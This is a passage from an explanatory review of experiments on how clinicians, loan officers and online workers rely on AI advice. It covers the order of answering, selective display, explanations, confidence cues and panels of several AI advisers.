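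Doctors in the AI-first group pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before they answered. The others first answered using conventional resources. They then pasted in the case along with their answers, which they could revise.

| | Average score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, without AI | 75% | – |
| AI first | 85% | 631 |
| Doctor first | 82% | 688 |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

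The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the group that answered first, but the difference was not significant, with a confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points against it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The group that answered first also seemed slower, by 57 seconds per case, or by 92 seconds after the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

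In the group that answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors consulted the model and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, but the trial can't separate that effect from the model's because no group revised its answers without the model. The researchers didn't plant errors in the advice, so the trial can't show which order protected better against wrong advice.

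Both groups gained more than the 2 points that access to GPT-4 added in Goh's trial. Everett and colleagues credit their design, but a simpler explanation for part of the gain is that their doctors had to give the model the whole case, while Goh's wrote their own questions. Also, fewer of Everett's doctors were new to generative AI.

In the trial, the doctors' answers seem to have influenced the language model's second opinions, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, and in 3% when the doctor had not. A doctor could therefore mistake a repetition of her own diagnosis for independent support. Developers could prevent this by having the model complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

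### Advice only when it should help

With selective display, the reviewer also judges first. The software then shows the advice only if it predicts that the algorithm is more likely than the reviewer to be right.

For *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Gali Noti and Yiling Chen built such a system from 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made about defendants. The records showed whether each defendant had broken the terms of release, so the software could learn when the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person. The researchers then tested it with 1,096 online workers, who predicted the risk that each defendant would break the terms. They scored each prediction as follows:

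score = 1 − error²

A prediction of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant behaves and 0.51 if he doesn't.

| | Average score | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 | – |
| Advice on a random selection of cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Advice on every case | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| Selective display | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Perfect selective display | 0.825 | 0.79 |

Everyone who received advice had made their own prediction first. Selective display showed the advice in 37% of cases, and the decision to show or withhold it was right 74% of the time. The perfect version used the defendants' actual outcomes, which no real system could have.

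Selective display did slightly better than constant advice. About a third of the defendants broke the terms, so a person who predicted 30% for everyone would also have scored about 0.78. The algorithm alone scored 0.80. Selective display also changed which errors people made. If predictions above 30% count as high risk, people with selective display wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to the terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people with constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42%.

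The risk is that people may follow advice more readily when it is rare. Among people who received advice on random cases, those who received less of it followed it more closely, even though they had no good reason to treat it as specially chosen. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect. The extra deference probably helped here, because the algorithm was better than most people. But selective display was still wrong about whether to show advice in about a quarter of cases, and a reviewer who assumes that advice appears only when she is wrong has little reason to check it.

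Telling a reviewer to be sceptical would also have a drawback. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) found that a learned display policy helped more when people followed the advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes an adviser that also considers how likely the reviewer is to accept a recommendation, because a recommendation she rejects can't improve her decision.

Giving advice less often may keep people deferring to it without making them defer more. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment on personal finance, experts who received advice on every question gradually accepted less of it. Experts whose AI sometimes gave no advice continued to accept the advice they did receive at about the same rate. The effect was only marginally significant, and non-experts showed no sign of it.

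### When the extra step pays

When the algorithm is accurate, the extra step usually helps only if accepting wrong advice is much worse than rejecting right advice. In Buçinca's experiment, forcing gained about 19 right answers per 100 meals when the advice was wrong and lost about 5 per 100 when it was right. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have gained about one right answer per 100 meals and lost about five. Accepting wrong advice would have to be five times as bad as rejecting right advice to make up for that.

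In breast screening, making radiologists judge a scan before they see the software's advice can help or hurt, depending on what the software finds. A radiologist who has already marked an area as suspicious is less likely to dismiss it when the software misses a cancer there. But if she has called a cancer harmless and the software correctly flags it, sticking to her first judgment could lead to the patient's death. A clinic could ask radiologists to judge first and also require a second look at any flag they want to dismiss.

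Whether recording an answer first helps depends partly on the reviewer's skill, because a less accurate reviewer has fewer right answers to keep. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90 of 100 cases, its errors are independent of the reviewer's, and recording an answer makes her 10 percentage points less likely to switch in any disagreement. A reviewer who is right in 60 cases then loses 3 right decisions per 100. One who is right in 85 loses 0.5, and one who is right in 95 gains 0.5. Less accurate reviewers therefore benefit only if recording an answer also helps them choose better when to switch, as it may have done in the face-matching experiment.

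The extra time matters most when cases are short or queues are long. An extra 92 seconds for each of 30 patients adds up to 46 minutes of a doctor's shift, and in Everett's trial it brought no measurable improvement over seeing the AI's analysis first. A doctor who is already short of time may also have too little left to reconsider her first answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For example, a bank could ask loan officers to decide first on applications where the algorithm is least certain, and show them its recommendation immediately on the rest.

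## Do explanations, confidence figures and warnings improve reliance?

A bank can also tell its loan officers more about each recommendation, such as the reasons for it, how confident the algorithm is, or whether it often fails on similar applications. In experiments, explanations have helped mostly when they made the advice quick to check. Information about how reliable the advice is in a given case looks more promising, though there is less evidence about it.

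Explanations are meant to help reviewers detect wrong answers. Suppose software recommends declining a loan because the applicant missed four payments. The loan officer opens the file, sees that the missed payments belong to another customer with the same name, and approves the loan. But reviewers may find almost any reason persuasive. If the software says that the applicant changed jobs twice in a year, the officer may find this sensible and decline the loan without noticing that each new job paid more than the last.

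### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared advice with and without explanations. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the material so that the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the test questions. Everyone who received advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for the answer to a test question.

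Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighting that explained the answer. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted it more often in both cases.

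The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried showing reasons for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Even so, 63% of people who saw these explanations on the test questions found the AI useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. As in Buçinca's experiment, people's opinions of a design did not reliably reflect how well it helped them decide.

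### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), argues that people follow wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort. Online workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

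Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, but not in the small or medium ones. People can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can check the path, but in a large maze, following a line is much faster than searching for a way out.

The explanation also had to be easy to use. When the researchers wrote the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

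Their argument amounts to a simple rule, which is to check the advice if:

chance that the advice is wrong × value of correcting it > cost of checking

In another experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze solved correctly, and people overrelied less with the larger bonus. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and checking always reveals the mistake, a check is worth 10 cents on average with the 50-cent bonus. The basic pay was $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so it is worth spending up to 30 seconds on a check. That is enough time to follow a highlighted path, which might take 15 seconds, but not to solve a large maze, which might take two minutes. With the 1-cent bonus, even a one-second check costs more than it is worth. Money can't be the only reason to check, though, because highlighting also helped people who received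 no bonus.

The effort of checking can also explain the results for beer reviews and test questions. A review may start with praise and end with a complaint, so a reader shown highlighted words of praise still has to read the rest. Reading took people only about 17 seconds per review anyway. Checking an argument for an answer to a law school question takes roughly as much thought as answering the question. In both tasks the explanation gave people a reason to agree without making mistakes much easier to find.

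The same rule predicts that people will check less under a deadline unless the explanation saves them time. This fits Haduong and Smith's finding that people made worse decisions when they had to read written explanations under a time limit.

Mazes are unusually favourable to explanations, however, because people can confirm the exit by following a valid path, or see that the explanation is wrong if the path crosses a wall. Few medical explanations can be checked this conclusively.

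### Heat maps from a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

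Each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the model biased by age, the map could highlight low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia.

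Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how the predictions changed this, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less, so heat maps might undo more than half of the harm or none of it. They didn't noticeably make clinicians more willing to accept biased predictions, unlike the explanations in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

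A heat map is quick to look at but hard to check, because it shows only where the model detected something, not what it detected or why that mattered. A clinician who sees colour over a patient's ribs might conclude that the model is using bone density, or that it has detected pneumonia in the lung behind them. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

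Other kinds of explanation have also made little difference. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants detected 60% to 62% of infections on average, whether they were shown the AI's performance figures, the factors behind its advice or examples of other cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that AI advice improved people's accuracy by similar amounts whether it came with no explanation, either of two kinds, or both.

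### Three ways to present a diagnosis

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which a doctor may find easier to check than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

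The ranges in the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right. For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis on it.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain over radiologists without AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

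Only the gain from step-by-step answers was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. They suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so radiologists stop looking for one that isn't on it.

The results for the list are a reason for caution, because doctors routinely list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and its first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients in the list format and four in the step-by-step format. If radiologists would have made the extra mistakes without GPT-4, some of their apparent deference to the list was agreement with a diagnosis they would have reached anyway.

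The evidence that radiologists checked the reasoning is weaker. They followed incorrect step-by-step answers about as often as incorrect single diagnoses, which came with hardly any reasoning. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was incorrect (94%) than when it was correct (91%). Radiologists checking each step would probably have hesitated over the faulty explanations, unless they already knew the diagnosis.

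Some of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for this in two ways. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that took account of GPT-4's errors, but the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists diagnosed 94% of these patients correctly with step-by-step answers, 96% with the list, 90% with a single diagnosis and 78% without AI. This comparison leaves out the patients for whom the format mattered most, so it doesn't show that format is unimportant.

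GPT-4 alone still did better than any group of radiologists. In the step-by-step format, it diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly, and radiologists followed it on about 15 of those on average. They also rejected its diagnosis for about three of the four patients it got wrong. If they had diagnosed those three correctly, they would have done better than GPT-4, so they must have replaced many of its wrong diagnoses with other wrong ones.

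### Confidence, track records and warnings

Reviewers can use a confidence figure to decide which advice to check, though it doesn't explain how the algorithm reached that advice. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 2023) asked 23 British health professionals about software that advises whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Twenty wanted to know which factors had contributed to its recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. The professionals used the software with and without explanations, and did not report significantly more trust in it or better understanding when it gave explanations.

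The beer reviews show how useful a confidence figure can be. The AI was right about 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident and 18 of the other 25. People working alone were right about 82% of the reviews. Without reading any explanation, someone could copy the AI's answers on the 25 high-confidence reviews, judge the rest with 82% accuracy, and score 89% overall. People who saw the AI's confidence also scored 89%, though they may not have used it this way. Their accuracy on the other 25 may also have been below 82%, since those reviews may have been harder for people too.

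In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people who saw the AI's uncertainty as well as its prediction were slightly more accurate than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.049). Confidence figures help only if they are calibrated, meaning that advice given with 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. If a system gives high confidence figures for wrong advice, reviewers will trust advice they should check.

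*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a study in which 272 people received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. People made better decisions when they were shown how well the AI had done on similar past cases, especially when it was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. People who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better.

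An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can change how often a reviewer follows the advice but can't help her decide which advice to reject. She can use accuracy on similar cases to identify groups for whom she should keep her own answer, such as the patients with metal implants in the earlier example.

Accuracy on similar cases can mislead too. If the software shows the doctor its record with patients of the same age, but its errors come from implants, the doctor won't see the problem in that figure. Accuracy figures from small groups are also unreliable. Software that is 90% accurate for a certain kind of patient will get three or more out of ten wrong about 7% of the time. For risk scores in court, the record leaves out everyone whom judges detained.

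Warnings about particular weaknesses work in a similar way. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. In a bird identification task, people could distinguish two kinds of woodpecker when they worked alone, but did much worse when they saw the AI's wrong predictions. A warning about this weakness restored their accuracy. Where warnings raised overall accuracy, however, the gain came mainly from people relying more on the AI in cases the warnings did not mention. A specific warning can therefore reduce underreliance too, which a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to do.

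### A traffic light for each diagnosis

The Pakistani team that had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to trained physicians later tested two cues together. In the trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had added serious errors to three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

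According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Physicians with the cues scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, the gain in the other three was about 15 points. But scores could also have fallen in the cases with sound advice, if an orange or red light made some physicians reject it.

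No participant saw only one cue, so the trial can't show which one worked. The study that Wang discusses suggests that the light had more effect than the general accuracy figure, because only the light varied between cases. The cues may also have worked together, since a physician who knows how often ChatGPT is wrong might take a red light more seriously.

The light is also AI advice, and it can be wrong. Half of the trial's recommendations contained planted errors, which makes a red light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations.

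| | Half are wrong | 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong recommendations | 400 | 40 |
| Red lights on right recommendations | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 30% |
| Wrong recommendations with no red light | 100 | 10 |

In the second situation, a physician who rejected every recommendation with a red light would reject more than two correct recommendations for each wrong one. She would do better to treat the light as a reason to check. If she checked only when the light was red, she would miss the other ten errors, which it didn't flag.

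Planted errors may also be easier for the models to detect than ChatGPT's own. If GPT-5.1 gives a wrong diagnosis because it has learned something false about a disease, it will probably rate that diagnosis highly, and the other two models may have learned the same thing. Testing the light on ChatGPT's own errors would show how much protection it gives in practice.

### Several AIs at once

The light combines the predictions of three models into one signal. A designer could instead show the reviewer each model's prediction, as Tsuchiya and Baba did in an experiment with one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted reoffending, strangers' incomes and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time and gave a short written explanation of its advice.

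Three advisers produced better final decisions than one in the income and dating tasks, but not significantly better ones in the reoffending task. Five advisers did not produce significantly better decisions than one in any task. The advisers' agreement mattered more than their number. The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it. The second column gives the chance that the majority is right if the advisers make independent errors.

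| Advisers for and against | Majority right, if independent | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

People switched answers most when the advisers were unanimous. This helped when the advisers were right, but it also led people to give up correct answers when the advisers were wrong. In the income task, people kept a correct answer only 21% of the time when all three advisers contradicted it, compared with 60% when two of the three did.

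Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this partly to pressure to conform. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", while others said they treated the advice as a vote. Following a unanimous panel more closely is also sensible if its members are independent. If three such advisers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and wrong in 2.7%, so when they agree they are right 93% of the time (34.3/37).

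Visible disagreement among advisers seems to make people hold on to their own answers, even when the evidence is equally strong. If errors are independent, a 3–2 majority is as reliable as a single adviser, because the two dissenting opinions cancel out two of the other three. Yet people switched less often for the 3–2 majority in all three tasks, and their accuracy did not improve after seeing such a split. They also switched less often for 4–1 than for 3–0, which are equally reliable for the same reason. These comparisons involve different groups of about 30 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

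A single dissenting adviser could therefore keep a reviewer from following the majority, whether the majority is right or wrong. In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone, but this did not significantly change how much people relied on them.

The advisers in this experiment were not really independent, because the researchers had trained them all on the same data. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their unanimous answer is also right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone can create an artificial majority by copying an AI. A hospital could do this by accident if it bought three diagnostic products built on the same language model, and a doctor who saw all three agree could not tell that she had received the same opinion three times.
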